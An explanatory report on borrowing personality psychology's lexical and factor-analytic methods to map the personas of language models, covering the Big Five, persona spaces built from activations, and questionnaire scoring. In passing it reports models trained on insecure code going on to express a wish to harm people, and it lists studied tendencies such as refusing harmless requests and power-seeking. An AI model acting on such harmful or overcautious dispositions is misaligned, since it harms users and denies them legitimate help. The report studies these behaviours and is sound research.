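# Using human personality measurement to map the personas of language models

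## What personality psychology offers and what a persona space is

Persona mapping is an attempt to describe the characters a language model can express by placing them on a few measured axes. The method comes from personality psychology. Psychologists collected the words people use to describe each other's character, asked large groups to rate themselves or their acquaintances on those words, and looked for a few broad dimensions underlying the ratings. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and the same program can write as a patient tutor, a pirate or a ghost. Each such character is a persona, whether it comes from a prompt, comes from training or is the model's default. Researchers want to know how personas differ, along how many dimensions, and whether a persona's position relative to the others helps predict what the model will do.

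### From the dictionary to the Big Five

The starting point is the lexical hypothesis, which holds that languages have words, usually single words, for the differences between people that matter most in daily life. If that is right, a dictionary contains a long but finite list of candidate traits, created by the language's speakers rather than by a theorist. *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* (Goldberg, 1993), a personal history by the psychologist who did much of the later work in English, credits the idea to Francis Galton, who was counting character words in a dictionary in 1884.

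In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through an unabridged English dictionary and listed almost 18,000 terms for describing people, which Allport called "a semantic nightmare". They sorted the terms into stable traits (sociable, fearful), temporary states (afraid, elated), judgments of a person (worthy, irritating), and a remaining group of physical features, talents and doubtful cases (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008, *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*). Most later work kept only the traits, about 4,500 words.

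The 4,500 terms were still far too many for the statistics of the day, so in the 1940s Raymond Cattell cut them to 35 variables, partly by judgement and partly by clustering. He concluded that twelve factors lay behind them, but nobody else could find twelve in his data. Donald Fiske found five in 1949 using 22 of the variables, and Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal found five again in 1961 when they reanalysed eight samples for the US Air Force. According to Goldberg, John Digman had long believed in ten factors when he checked some classic correlation tables and found clerical errors in two of Cattell's. Digman then saw that five-factor solutions agreed across studies, while solutions with more factors did not.

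All of this rested on Cattell's 35 variables, and Warren Norman argued that the five factors were in Cattell's selection from the start. Norman compiled a new list of trait words and sorted it into 75 categories of meaning, expecting a fuller vocabulary to show more dimensions. Goldberg tested this by having people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives, scoring Norman's categories as scales, and factoring the scales. The first five factors were the familiar ones. He got much the same result from 475 common adjectives, in both self-ratings and peer ratings. In 1992 he reduced the set to 100 marker adjectives, keeping only words that belonged clearly to one factor. Research on language models often uses these 100 words. Because Goldberg chose them for their clean fit, they will yield five factors more readily than adjectives chosen at random.

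The factors are the Big Five. Extraversion contrasts talkative, assertive and active people with silent and reserved ones. Agreeableness runs from kindness and trust to hostility and selfishness, and conscientiousness from thoroughness to carelessness. Neuroticism covers nervousness and moodiness, and its reverse is called emotional stability. The last factor contrasts imagination and curiosity with shallowness, and psychologists still disagree over whether to call it openness or intellect. Tupes and Christal had called it culture. Goldberg considers that label a historical accident, because Cattell had replaced his variables for intellect with an intelligence test and later dropped the test, which left most of intellect out of the data. "Big" refers to the breadth of the factors, each of which sums up hundreds of narrower traits, and nobody in this tradition claims that people differ in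 only five ways.

The main rival to the Big Five is HEXACO, which has six factors: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. In the 2000s Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and their colleagues compared studies of adjectives in seven languages, including Dutch, Hungarian and Korean, and found a recurring sixth factor with honesty and humility at one end and deceit and egotism at the other. Zhou, Saucier and colleagues (2009) note that adding this factor changes some of the others. Agreeableness becomes a matter of even temper against hostility, and vulnerability against self-assurance replaces emotional stability. Factor analysis cannot find a dimension that no word on the list expresses, and according to *On the Curious History of the Big Six*, the English studies missed honesty because their word lists left out much of the vocabulary of morality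 and integrity.

It is also unclear how well the Big Five generalizes across languages and cultures. Saucier and Goldberg, in *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors*, reviewed English and twelve other languages and found that some reproduce the Big Five better than others. Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, list several failures to reproduce it outside Western cultures. They also note that the data are limited, since the largest English set, with 1,710 adjectives, comes from only about 300 students. The Big Five is a good summary of how English speakers rate people, but that doesn't justify treating it as the known answer against which to grade a language model.

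### Factors and components

Factor analysis and principal component analysis both turn many measurements into a few axes. People use the names loosely, and the difference matters.

Take one person's ratings on p adjectives, standardised so that each adjective has mean 0 and variance 1 across people, and write them as a column of numbers x. Factor analysis supposes that

x = Λf + e

where f holds the person's scores on a few unobserved factors, Λ is a table of loadings giving the weight of each factor in each adjective, and e is whatever is peculiar to each adjective, including error. The entries of e must not correlate with one another or with the factors. Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, shows what follows when the factors are themselves uncorrelated and have variance 1. The correlation between two adjectives is then the product of their loadings on factor one, plus the product of their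 loadings on factor two, and so on. Two words correlate only because they share factors.

Principal component analysis makes no such assumption. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. A component is a weighted sum of the measurements, so anyone can compute it exactly. A factor is a hypothetical variable, and according to the documentation for the statistics software SAS, even complete data on a whole population would only allow an estimate of people's scores on it.

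An example with invented correlations shows both at work.

| | talkative | energetic | cooperative | trustful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkative | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| energetic | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| cooperative | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| trustful | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The four words already form two visible pairs, talkative with energetic and cooperative with trustful. The first principal component has a loading of 0.71 on all four words and accounts for half of the total variance. It separates people whom raters describe favourably overall from those they do not. The second accounts for another 30 per cent, with loadings of 0.55 on talkative and energetic and −0.55 on cooperative and trustful. Neither component is extraversion or agreeableness, but rotating the two axes by 45 degrees makes them look like those traits. Talkative and energetic then load 0.89 on one axis and 0.11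 on the other, while cooperative and trustful do the reverse.

The rotated axes describe the data exactly as well as the original ones. According to SAS, the choice between rotations therefore rests on ease of interpretation or on theory, and any conclusion that depends on one rotation being the right one is invalid. Psychologists have faced this problem. Dean Peabody's analyses gave a general good–bad axis plus two descriptive axes. Goldberg advocated that scheme for years, finding it more elegant than the Big Five, in which every factor except extraversion is heavily evaluative.

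Factor analysis of the same table gives different numbers, because it models only the variance the words share. If all four adjectives have the same amount of private variance, that amount must be 0.4, and the loadings are 0.63 on one factor and plus or minus 0.45 on the other (0.76 and 0.13 after rotation). Multiplying these loadings out reproduces the correlations of 0.6 and 0.2 in the table. The two components give 0.8 and 0.2, because they also include some of the variance private to each word. Without the assumption of equal private variance, the factor analysis has no single answer, since by Shalizi's way of counting, two factors and four adjectives leave seven unknowns and only six correlations. Real studies avoid this problem by using many more words, and they have rules, of varying quality, for deciding how many factors to keep.

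A good fit also doesn't prove that a factor exists. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren's marks correlated in the pattern that one common factor would produce, and concluded that general intelligence must exist. Shalizi calls this inference fallacious, and the pattern did not hold in later, larger batteries of tests.

### One model, many personas

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model on a large body of human writing, including novels, interviews and arguments on web forums. Information about what sort of person is speaking helps the model predict the next line of an argument.

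*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chat system as playing a role. Unlike an actor, who settles on a part beforehand, a language model starts with a range of characters that fit the text so far, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on. The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. If a model is asked to think of an object, answers questions about it, and then reveals it, regenerating that last reply may produce a different object that is equally consistent with all the earlier answers, because no object was fixed at the start. Similarly, a model's replies need not come from one fixed character, so a personality score describes a persona in a particular context more directly than it describes the network.

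Chat models have a default persona, known as the Assistant. It results from post-training, in which developers follow the first phase of training with further training on dialogues to make the model's replies helpful and harmless. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training mostly selects and refines a character from the repertoire the model already has. This could explain some odd results, such as models that researchers trained to write insecure code going on to express a wish to harm people. On this account, the training examples are evidence about who is speaking, and a person who slips vulnerabilities into someone's program is probably malicious in other ways too. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, and leave open whether something besides the persona also drives a model's behaviour. Persona mapping requires only that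 a model's personas differ in measurable ways, so it does not depend on the account being complete.

### How a persona becomes a point

The trace can be in the text, or in the numbers from which the model computes the text. A model of this kind is a stack of layers. At each layer, it keeps a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for each token. Attention adds information from other tokens to this vector, and a small network adds the result of processing each token by itself. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists several names for the running total, including hidden state, activation vector and residual stream; this report calls it an activation. In Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, each activation has 3,584 numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that the model turns the activation after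 the last layer into probabilities for the next token. Any difference between a pirate's next word and an accountant's must therefore appear in the activations by that point.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used activations to build a persona space for each of three open models. They drew up 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five instructions for each role telling the model to play it. Under each instruction, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Another language model read the responses, and the researchers discarded those in which the role was not evident. For each role, they then averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining responses to get the role vector.

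Subtracting the mean of all the role vectors from each one leaves what is particular to that role. Each persona is then a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the persona space is the much smaller space spanned by the differences between these points. Principal component analysis finds the axes of the persona space, and a persona's coordinate on an axis is the dot product of its centred role vector with that axis. The default Assistant's point is calculated in the same way, from responses the model gives when it has no role to play. In all three models, this point lies at one extreme of the leading component, which led to the idea of an Assistant Axis.

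Since every role answers the same questions, differences in topic should largely cancel in the averages, but differences in word choice will remain. A pirate's role vector will contain both the pirate's vocabulary and his recklessness, and averaging cannot separate them.

### The borrowed procedure

Work on personas in language models follows the psychologists' steps, with substitutions. In *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) stay close to the original method. They gave models short personal stories and measured the probability the models assigned to each of Goldberg's 100 adjectives as a description of the story's author. The table compares their version and that of Lu and colleagues with the human one.

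| Step | Human studies | Suh and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose traits | Adjectives from the dictionary | Goldberg's 100 adjectives | None; the variables are the numbers in the activation |
| Choose what to measure them on | People | Stories written by GPT-4 | 275 roles |
| Collect scores or activations | Ratings of oneself or of peers | Log-probability of each adjective, given the story | Mean activation for each role |
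| Extract axes | Factor analysis | Singular value decomposition, a matrix method closely related to principal component analysis | Principal component analysis |
| Name the axes | By the words with high loadings | By comparison with Goldberg's published loadings | By the roles at either end |
| Check against behaviour | For example, college grades | Trait labels from which GPT-4 wrote the stories | Pushing activations along an axis and observing the replies |

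The entry on grades refers to a 1967 finding, reported by Goldberg, that students' scores on a factor close to conscientiousness correlated 0.43 with their grades. Without a link like this to behavior, a factor might only reflect how raters habitually use words. Suh and colleagues' check is weaker because it compares one model's reading of a story with another model's instructions for writing it, and doesn't measure any other behavior by either model.

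Studies of this kind also differ in which items they compare and in what makes two items close. In human studies, two adjectives are close if the same people score high on both. For Suh and colleagues, two adjectives are close if the same stories make both probable. Lu and colleagues compare roles, and two roles are close if the model's activations are similar while it plays them. Trait words enter their analysis only when a researcher inspects the ends of an axis and names it, so an axis called "empathetic to blunt" was not derived from correlations between people's scores on adjectives, as agreeableness was.

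### Three questions that look like one

A claim that a language model "has" the Big Five can answer any of three questions:

1. Does the model know how human traits go together?
2. Does it describe itself by them?
3. Does its behaviour vary along them?

Knowledge of how human traits relate to one another is the easiest to establish. Cutler and Condon extracted the similarities between 435 adjectives from language models and compared the resulting factors with those from human ratings of the same words. The first three factors matched with coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, where 1 is identity, but neuroticism and openness came out weakly. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct act out both extremes of 385 traits and took the difference in its activations for each trait. The similarities between these trait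 vectors correlated 0.77 with the relations between the same traits in volunteers' ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. This is strong evidence that the model has learned how these traits relate in human judgements and uses that knowledge when it writes in character. Suh and colleagues found that five components matching the Big Five made up 74.3 per cent of the variance in their scores. This is weaker evidence because GPT-4 had written the stories in their study to Big Five specifications, so the five-way variation was already in the material.

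None of this touches the model's own character. A biographer may know perfectly well that talkative people tend to be energetic and be neither.

To measure how a model describes itself, researchers give it a questionnaire. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave six small models a standard Big Five inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, each before and after post-training. The post-trained versions gave steadier answers, and their traits correlated largely as they do in people, with higher conscientiousness accompanying higher self-regulation and higher neuroticism accompanying lower self-regulation. These results could reflect a personality that formed during post-training, but knowledge alone could also produce them, because a model that has learned how conscientious people talk about themselves can fill in a questionnaire consistently.

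So Han and colleagues also tested behaviour. Twelve post-trained models played a card game that measures risk-taking, took a test of social bias, stated their confidence in factual answers, and faced a user who disagreed with them on moral dilemmas. Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and task behaviour were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. A prompt to be agreeable sharply raised the models' agreeableness scores but barely changed how readily they gave in to the user.

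This result is not conclusive. The largest models did better, with 68 per cent of links between traits and behaviour in the human direction for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3-235B, although only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance. Much stronger models have appeared since. The scoring also treats the human direction as the correct one, so a model whose behaviour varied with its traits in a regular but different way would score badly. Lu and colleagues instead took an axis from the model's own activations and steered the model along it. When they steered models away from the Assistant, the models took on other identities more readily. Behaviour does vary along this axis, but an axis found this way need not correspond to any human trait.

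## Choosing the traits and what stands in for the people

Factor analysis and principal component analysis both start from a table with a column for each trait and a row for each thing the researcher scored. In psychology, the rows are people. Both methods only summarise how the columns vary together across the rows, so the choice of traits and rows limits what any later step can find. With language models, researchers can choose both much more freely. A model can rate a persona on two thousand adjectives, which would tire a human rater, and researchers can produce as many personas as their budget allows.

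### The list of traits

Goldberg's 100 markers suit a study that compares a model with people, because published human loadings exist for them. The set has twenty adjectives for each Big Five factor. It leaves out words that belong to two factors, as well as words missing from the longer lists it was drawn from, including much of the moral vocabulary.

Saucier (1997), in *Effects of Variable Selection on the Factor Structure of Person Descriptors*, tested how much such omissions matter. He had fifteen judges sort 500 of the most familiar English words for describing people into dispositions, temporary states, social evaluations and physical appearance, and collected 700 self-ratings and 201 ratings of acquaintances. The disposition words gave a stable Big Five, whether or not the words for temporary states were included. The wider list added two more stable factors, one for attractiveness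 and one resembling what earlier studies had called negative valence, defined by words such as "evil" and "vicious". A three-factor solution hardly changed with the choice of words. Cutler and Condon likewise found that the structure they extracted from language models held with lists of 1,710 and 18,000 terms. The few broadest axes therefore seem to change little with the choice of word list, while the smaller ones depend on it.

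David Condon and colleagues later compiled 2,818 adjectives from the older lexical research. A list that long probably omits few English trait adjectives, but many of its words are rare. Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, found only 1,945 of them in a million Reddit comments. They also sorted the full list into six groups using a language model's vectors for the words. The tightest group included "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent" and "unintelligent", which share a negative prefix as much as a meaning. The poor grouping may be partly due to their method, which gave the model each word without a surrounding sentence.

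Rare words also cause problems in ratings. Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, had GPT-4 rate itself on 1,710 adjectives while playing 310 invented people. One adjective was "underogatory", whose only use in the *Oxford English Dictionary* dates from 1659. More than 80 per cent of the personas rated both this word and its opposite, "derogatory", as extremely inaccurate.

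A researcher can also ask a language model for the list, as Lu and colleagues did when they developed their 275 roles with Claude Sonnet 4. This is quick, and the list can include things that no dictionary of human character would, such as a hive. But the list is not a sample from any known population of words. It will lack terms that the model seldom produces, and if the model's training discouraged dark subjects, the missing terms may well be the words for serious vice.

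None of these lists covers much of the behavior peculiar to chat models, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, began a questionnaire on such habits by writing twenty direct statements for each of twelve tendencies documented in research on AI safety and evaluation, including hedging and refusing harmless requests. The items deliberately leave out inner states. They also leave out any habit not documented by then, and there are no human self-reports to compare with the models' answers.

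*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) mixes the two vocabularies in a list of 24 traits that includes narcissism, cooperation, power-seeking and claiming to be sentient. A list that short can show how the chosen traits relate to each other, but it is unlikely to reveal a dimension the researchers had not thought of.

### How a list makes its own first axis

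Suppose a list has ten adjectives. Eight are perfect synonyms for one trait, say "cautious", and two are perfect synonyms for an unrelated trait, say "witty". Adjectives in the same group correlate at 1 and adjectives in different groups correlate at 0, so the correlation matrix has an eight-by-eight block of ones, a two-by-two block of ones, and zeros elsewhere.

A block of n ones has a single non-zero eigenvalue, equal to n, and its eigenvector weights the n words equally. The eigenvalues of this matrix are therefore 8 and 2, followed by eight zeros. Ten standardised adjectives have a total variance of 10, so the first component accounts for 80 per cent of it and the second for 20 per cent. Caution comes first because more of the adjectives describe it, whether or not it matters more than wit, and wit would come first if it had eight words and caution had two.

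Real synonyms correlate imperfectly. If every pair of the n words in a group has correlation r, the group's largest eigenvalue is 1 + (n − 1)r. With r = 0.5, the eight words for caution give 4.5 and the two for wit give 1.5, so caution still gets three times the variance of wit. A trait with only one word on the list can still form a component with an eigenvalue of 1, but factor analysis will not find it, because the word shares no variance with any other.

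The same formula explains some of the tidiness of the Big Five. Five unrelated groups of twenty words, all equally coherent, give five equal eigenvalues, so Goldberg's markers favour five factors of similar size by construction. Peabody (1987), in *Selecting Representative Trait Adjectives*, sorted 571 terms into categories of meaning, chose 57 two-ended scales to represent them, and had judges rate how similar the scales were in meaning to the individual terms. The ratings gave six factors, the first three of which accounted for 70 per cent of the variance.

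A believer in the lexical hypothesis could answer that eight common words for caution are themselves evidence that speakers care about caution, since Saucier's version of the hypothesis links an attribute's importance to how heavily the language represents it. That defence works for a representative sample of a dictionary, but not for a list that a researcher or a language model made up, where the number of synonyms reflects how the author wrote the list.

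Averaging the synonyms into one score per trait before the analysis removes the imbalance. In the example, this leaves two uncorrelated columns with eigenvalues of 1 and 1, so every direction explains the same amount of variance. Someone still has to judge which words count as synonyms, but readers can inspect that judgement. Rerunning the analysis after deleting half of the largest group is another easy check.

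When each row is a role and each column is one of the numbers in an activation, the choice of roles affects how much variance lies along each axis. Suppose a fraction p of the roles are fantastical, such as ghosts, the rest are office jobs, such as accountants, and the two groups lie a distance d apart in activation space. Ignoring the spread inside each group, the variance along the line between them is p(1 − p)d². An even split gives 0.25d², and a list with one fantastical role in ten gives 0.09d². The variance falls by almost two-thirds even though the model is the same, so this axis may no longer be the one with the most variance.

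Lu and colleagues partly guarded against this by repeating their procedure with 240 traits instead of the roles. The leading component again ran from Assistant-like traits (conscientious, methodical, calm) to flippant, mercurial and bitter ones. The agreement between two different lists is good evidence that the axis exists, though its share of the variance still depends on the mix of roles or traits in the list.

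### What fills the rows

Six kinds of row are in use, and each captures a different kind of variance.

If each row is a different model, the variance comes from how developers built and trained the models. Such rows are scarce. Contreras had 25 models from 17 developers, which can yield at most 24 components, however many items the table has. Models from the same developer probably resemble each other, so the effective number of rows is even smaller.

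Repeated runs of one model under one prompt capture only the randomness of drawing tokens, which may be very small. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) measured cultural values in a system called JEV and found an intraclass correlation of 0.997 over 30 repeated calls, meaning that almost none of the variation came from repetition. The study therefore treated personas, not calls, as the units of replication. Likewise, 750 rows from 30 runs of each of 25 models still represent only 25 models. Contreras weighted the runs so that each model counted once, then refitted the factors on the models' averages and got nearly the same factors. Han and colleagues gave each model, temperature and prompt its own baseline in one of their regressions, which serves a similar purpose.

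Researchers can prompt a single model to play different roles, which varies the character while holding the model fixed. The variance across roles then reflects the range of personas the model can express on request, including many it would never adopt without being asked.

Fictional characters and invented biographies are similar to roles, but researchers mostly use them to study how a model represents people. The choice of characters can strongly affect the results. Mercer and colleagues ran their study with two populations of GPT-4 biographies. The first followed the occupations in the 2021 census for England and Wales, and its analyses often produced a factor for dishonesty before any other. The second leaned towards professionals, with 20 architects and 20 entrepreneurs, and had no such factor. The researchers mainly attribute this difference to the biographies. They had asked for two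 good facts and one bad fact about each person, and for the second population GPT-4 tended to supply mild faults such as bad time management. All the personas in that population gave identical answers to 44 adjectives, including "deceitful" and "treacherous", compared with seven in the first. Answers that don't vary can't correlate with anything, so a dishonesty factor could hardly have appeared.

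Psychologists have seen the same effect in people. Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants Of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, found that every factor shrank when the targets were restricted to people whom raters evaluated alike, and that the second factor (agreeableness in the usual numbering) shrank most. A set of well-behaved assistants is restricted in the same way. Peabody and Goldberg also compared ratings of real people with judgements about how traits relate in principle. The structures were similar, but those from the judgements in principle were simpler. An unusually clean structure in a model's ratings of invented people may therefore reflect general beliefs about traits more than the individual characters.

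*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) built personas from census data and from fictional characters in Wikidata, and found that more detailed profiles gave more stable and more distinguishable trait scores. With thin profiles, more of the variance between rows is noise.

If each row is a conversation, the data capture how one persona changes with the situation. In people's online posts, *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) attributed 72 to 74 per cent of the variance in 26 psychological measures to differences between posts by the same person. With chat models, the difficulty is that conversations also differ in subject. Lu and colleagues' persona components explained only 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variance in activations across 18,777 ordinary Assistant replies. They think the rest probably concerns content and syntax, so if a component analysis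 were run directly on conversations, its first components might well reflect topic rather than character.

The last kind is the trained adapter, which captures what training changes. *Fine-Tuned Multi-Agent Framework for Detecting OCEAN in Life Narratives* (2026) applied principal component analysis to the weight changes of models trained on different levels of the Big Five traits, and the traits were well separated. This is weak evidence about personality because each adapter had its own training data, so some separation was to be expected.

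Hunter and colleagues raised each of their 24 traits in turn and measured how the others changed, using four methods: an instruction in the prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. The side effects of fine-tuning correlated 0.71 with those of fine-tuning other models, 0.58 with those of instructing the same model, and 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning on the same model. The side effects thus seem to depend more on the method than on the model, although two of the three models were the same Qwen model before and after post-training, which may have raised the 0.71 correlation.

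Two of their other results matter for any factor analysis of trained variants. First, the models changed in characteristic ways whatever trait the researchers targeted. If this common drift is stronger in some variants than in others, it could form its own axis. Second, the side effects of fine-tuning were asymmetric. Raising spitefulness altered a model's reasoning style far more than the reverse, and across all pairs of traits, the effects in the two directions had a correlation of only 0.18. Factor analysis cannot show this asymmetry because it relies on correlations, which have no direction.

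### Between models and within a model

Suppose a researcher scores three models on warmth and frankness in the same three conversations. The scores are invented, and each pair gives warmth first.

| | Conversation 1 | Conversation 2 | Conversation 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Model B | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |
| Model C | 7, 9 | 8, 8 | 9, 7 | 8, 8 |

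Across the three models' averages, warmth and frankness correlate at +1, perhaps because better training improves both. Within each model they correlate at −1, because a conversation that makes the model warmer also makes it less frank. A study with models as rows would therefore find one trait with warmth and frankness at the same end, while a study of any single model would find them at opposite ends.

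Pooling all nine rows gives a third correlation, 0.8. The products of the two traits' deviations from their means sum to 54 between models and −6 within them, for a total of 48, and each trait's squared deviations sum to 60. If the models' averages were 4, 5 and 6 instead of 2, 5 and 8, with the same pattern inside each model, the pooled correlation would be zero. It depends on how far apart the models' averages are, so it doesn't measure the correlation either between models or within them.

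*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) pools data in this way when it correlates models' economic and social positions on the Political Compass test over every combination of model and run. It also reports the variance between runs for each model, which helps readers judge how much the pooling matters.

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether results about a population carry over to its members. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, use typing as an example. People who type faster make fewer errors, because good typists are both quick and accurate, but forcing anyone to type faster produces more errors. In 2004 Peter Molenaar used ergodicity, a condition borrowed from thermodynamics, to set out when population results apply to individuals. Hamaker and Schuurman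 (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, explain that it requires each person's means, variances and correlations to stay the same over time and to be the same for everyone. Processes in people rarely meet both requirements. *Idiographic Traits*, a review of work on individual personality, reports that people have personality structures of their own, which are sensitive to the situation.

In 2003, Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued that in a standard factor model, differences in a trait may cause differences in test scores between people, but the trait has no causal role inside any one person. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a latent variable such as a trait must act within individuals to be a cause at all. In *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom credits Weinberger with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind such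 models are. On either view, a "caution" factor found across 25 language models may sort them correctly even if no single thing inside any of them makes it more cautious in every way.

Fresh runs of one language model under one fixed prompt are independent draws from the same distribution, so they meet both of Molenaar's conditions, which people almost never do. The conditions fail when a study compares different models, and they can fail within a long conversation, where the growing text changes what the model is responding to. Researchers can also steer or train a model to test whether an axis that separates models also governs behaviour within a single model.

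### Matching the rows to the question

| Question | Rows to use | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| How do current models differ? | One averaged row per model | Leave out one developer at a time and refit |
| What does a model believe about human traits? | Many detailed fictional people | Include serious vices, and check for columns that never vary |
| Which personas can a model express? | Prompted roles in that model | Change the mix of roles and rerun |
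| How does the Assistant vary with the situation? | Conversations without a role prompt | Balance the topics |
| What else changes when training alters a trait? | Trained variants or adapters of one model | Train some on neutral data to measure drift, and keep the direction of each effect |
| How repeatable is a score? | Repeated runs | Use them to estimate error, not to find traits |

A study that needs more than one of these answers should give every model the same personas and the same conversations, so that it can separate the sources of variance. An analysis of differences between models should use each model's average across its rows. An analysis of variation within models should first subtract each model's average from its rows, then pool the remainders only if the models show similar correlations. The reported sample size should be the number of independent units at the level being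 analysed, which is at most 25 for a comparison of 25 models.

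## Giving a model a personality questionnaire and checking the scores

A personality inventory is a list of short statements, called items, each counting towards a trait. People rate how well each item describes them, usually from 1 to 5, and their score on a trait is the average over its items. Many inventories include reverse-keyed items, for which agreement counts against the trait. "I keep my cool" is a reverse-keyed item for neuroticism, so on a 1-to-5 scale the scorer subtracts the answer from 6 before averaging. Giving an inventory to a language model is quick and nearly always yields a full set of scores, but finding out whether those scores describe anything takes far more work.

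### Asking the questions

Each prompt needs an instruction, a questionnaire item and the answer options. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues also began each prompt with a short biography, such as one of an animal-shelter worker who likes mushroom ravioli, and told the model to answer in a way that matched it. With a biography, the scores describe a persona the model is playing, so a researcher who wants to describe the Assistant leaves the biography out.

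Starting a new conversation for each item is the safer default, because no answer can then depend on another and the order of the items cannot matter. When the items share a conversation, the model can match its answers to earlier ones, so some of the consistency comes from the transcript. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on three models. On a consistency index with a maximum of 1, Llama 2 scored 0.94 in a shared conversation and 0.85 in separate ones, while the two methods differed by only 0.02 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

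Repeating the same prompt produces little variation in a model's answers. Sühr and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without personas at three temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens) and found no variation on most items. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) collected 401 questionnaires from GPT-4 Turbo at temperatures between 0 and 1. They had to leave the model out of their factor analysis because its answers to several items never changed.

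A researcher can take a model's answer from the text it generates or, with access to the probabilities, from those it assigns to "1" through "5" as the next token. The probabilities can be turned into a score by taking the most likely answer, as Serapio-García and colleagues did, or the average. If a model gives 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the most likely answer is 4 and the average is 4.2. The average preserves small differences that a single answer hides. Some researchers also predict questionnaire scores from a model's activations.

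Written replies are harder to score. When Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, kept only replies that began with a digit, an overwhelming share were 3s. They therefore let the models write freely and took the first digit anywhere in the reply. This recovers more answers, but a reply that begins by restating the 1-to-5 scale would count as a 1. Researchers also differ in how they treat failures to answer. Peereboom and colleagues discarded them, whereas Sühr and colleagues scored them as 3, which makes a model that doesn't answer look moderate.

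Models can also favour an option because of its label or position. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a study of GPT models' moral choices in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the preferences. A careful study therefore presents each item with its options in more than one order.

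Another approach drops the agreement scale and asks what the model would do. A scenario item for conscientiousness might describe a deadline and an invitation from a friend, then offer several actions that show more or less of the trait. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) introduced TRAIT, a large multiple-choice test set of such items. According to Bai and colleagues, the models' answers showed some consistency, which training data influenced, but prompting had limited success in producing high psychopathy or low conscientiousness. Scenarios are closer to the situations a chat model meets, and they contain no statement to agree with. However, the model still chooses among labelled options, so the high-trait option should appear equally often in each position. The choice is also only a report of what the model would do.

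### Reliability and validity

Serapio-García and colleagues tested models' personality scores by the standards psychologists apply to a new questionnaire. They gave 18 models two Big Five inventories, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory, along with 11 tests of related matters such as mood, aggression and creativity. They made 1,250 versions of every item by combining 50 biographies, five wordings of the instruction and five wordings of the answer scale. With 419 items, each model gave 523,750 responses. A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, but the models are from earlier generations, from PaLM and Llama 2 to GPT-4o.

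The first requirement is reliability, which here means that the items of a scale agree with one another. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha. For k standardised items with an average correlation of r,

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Psychologists commonly look for a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.70. Alpha rises with both the number of items and how strongly they correlate, so ten items that correlate at 0.61 and sixty that correlate at only 0.20 both give 0.94. On the IPIP-NEO, which has sixty items per trait, the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM 62B had an average alpha in the mid to high 0.90s. Alphas for PaLM 62B, which is the same size but not instruction-tuned, ranged from −0.55 to 0.67.

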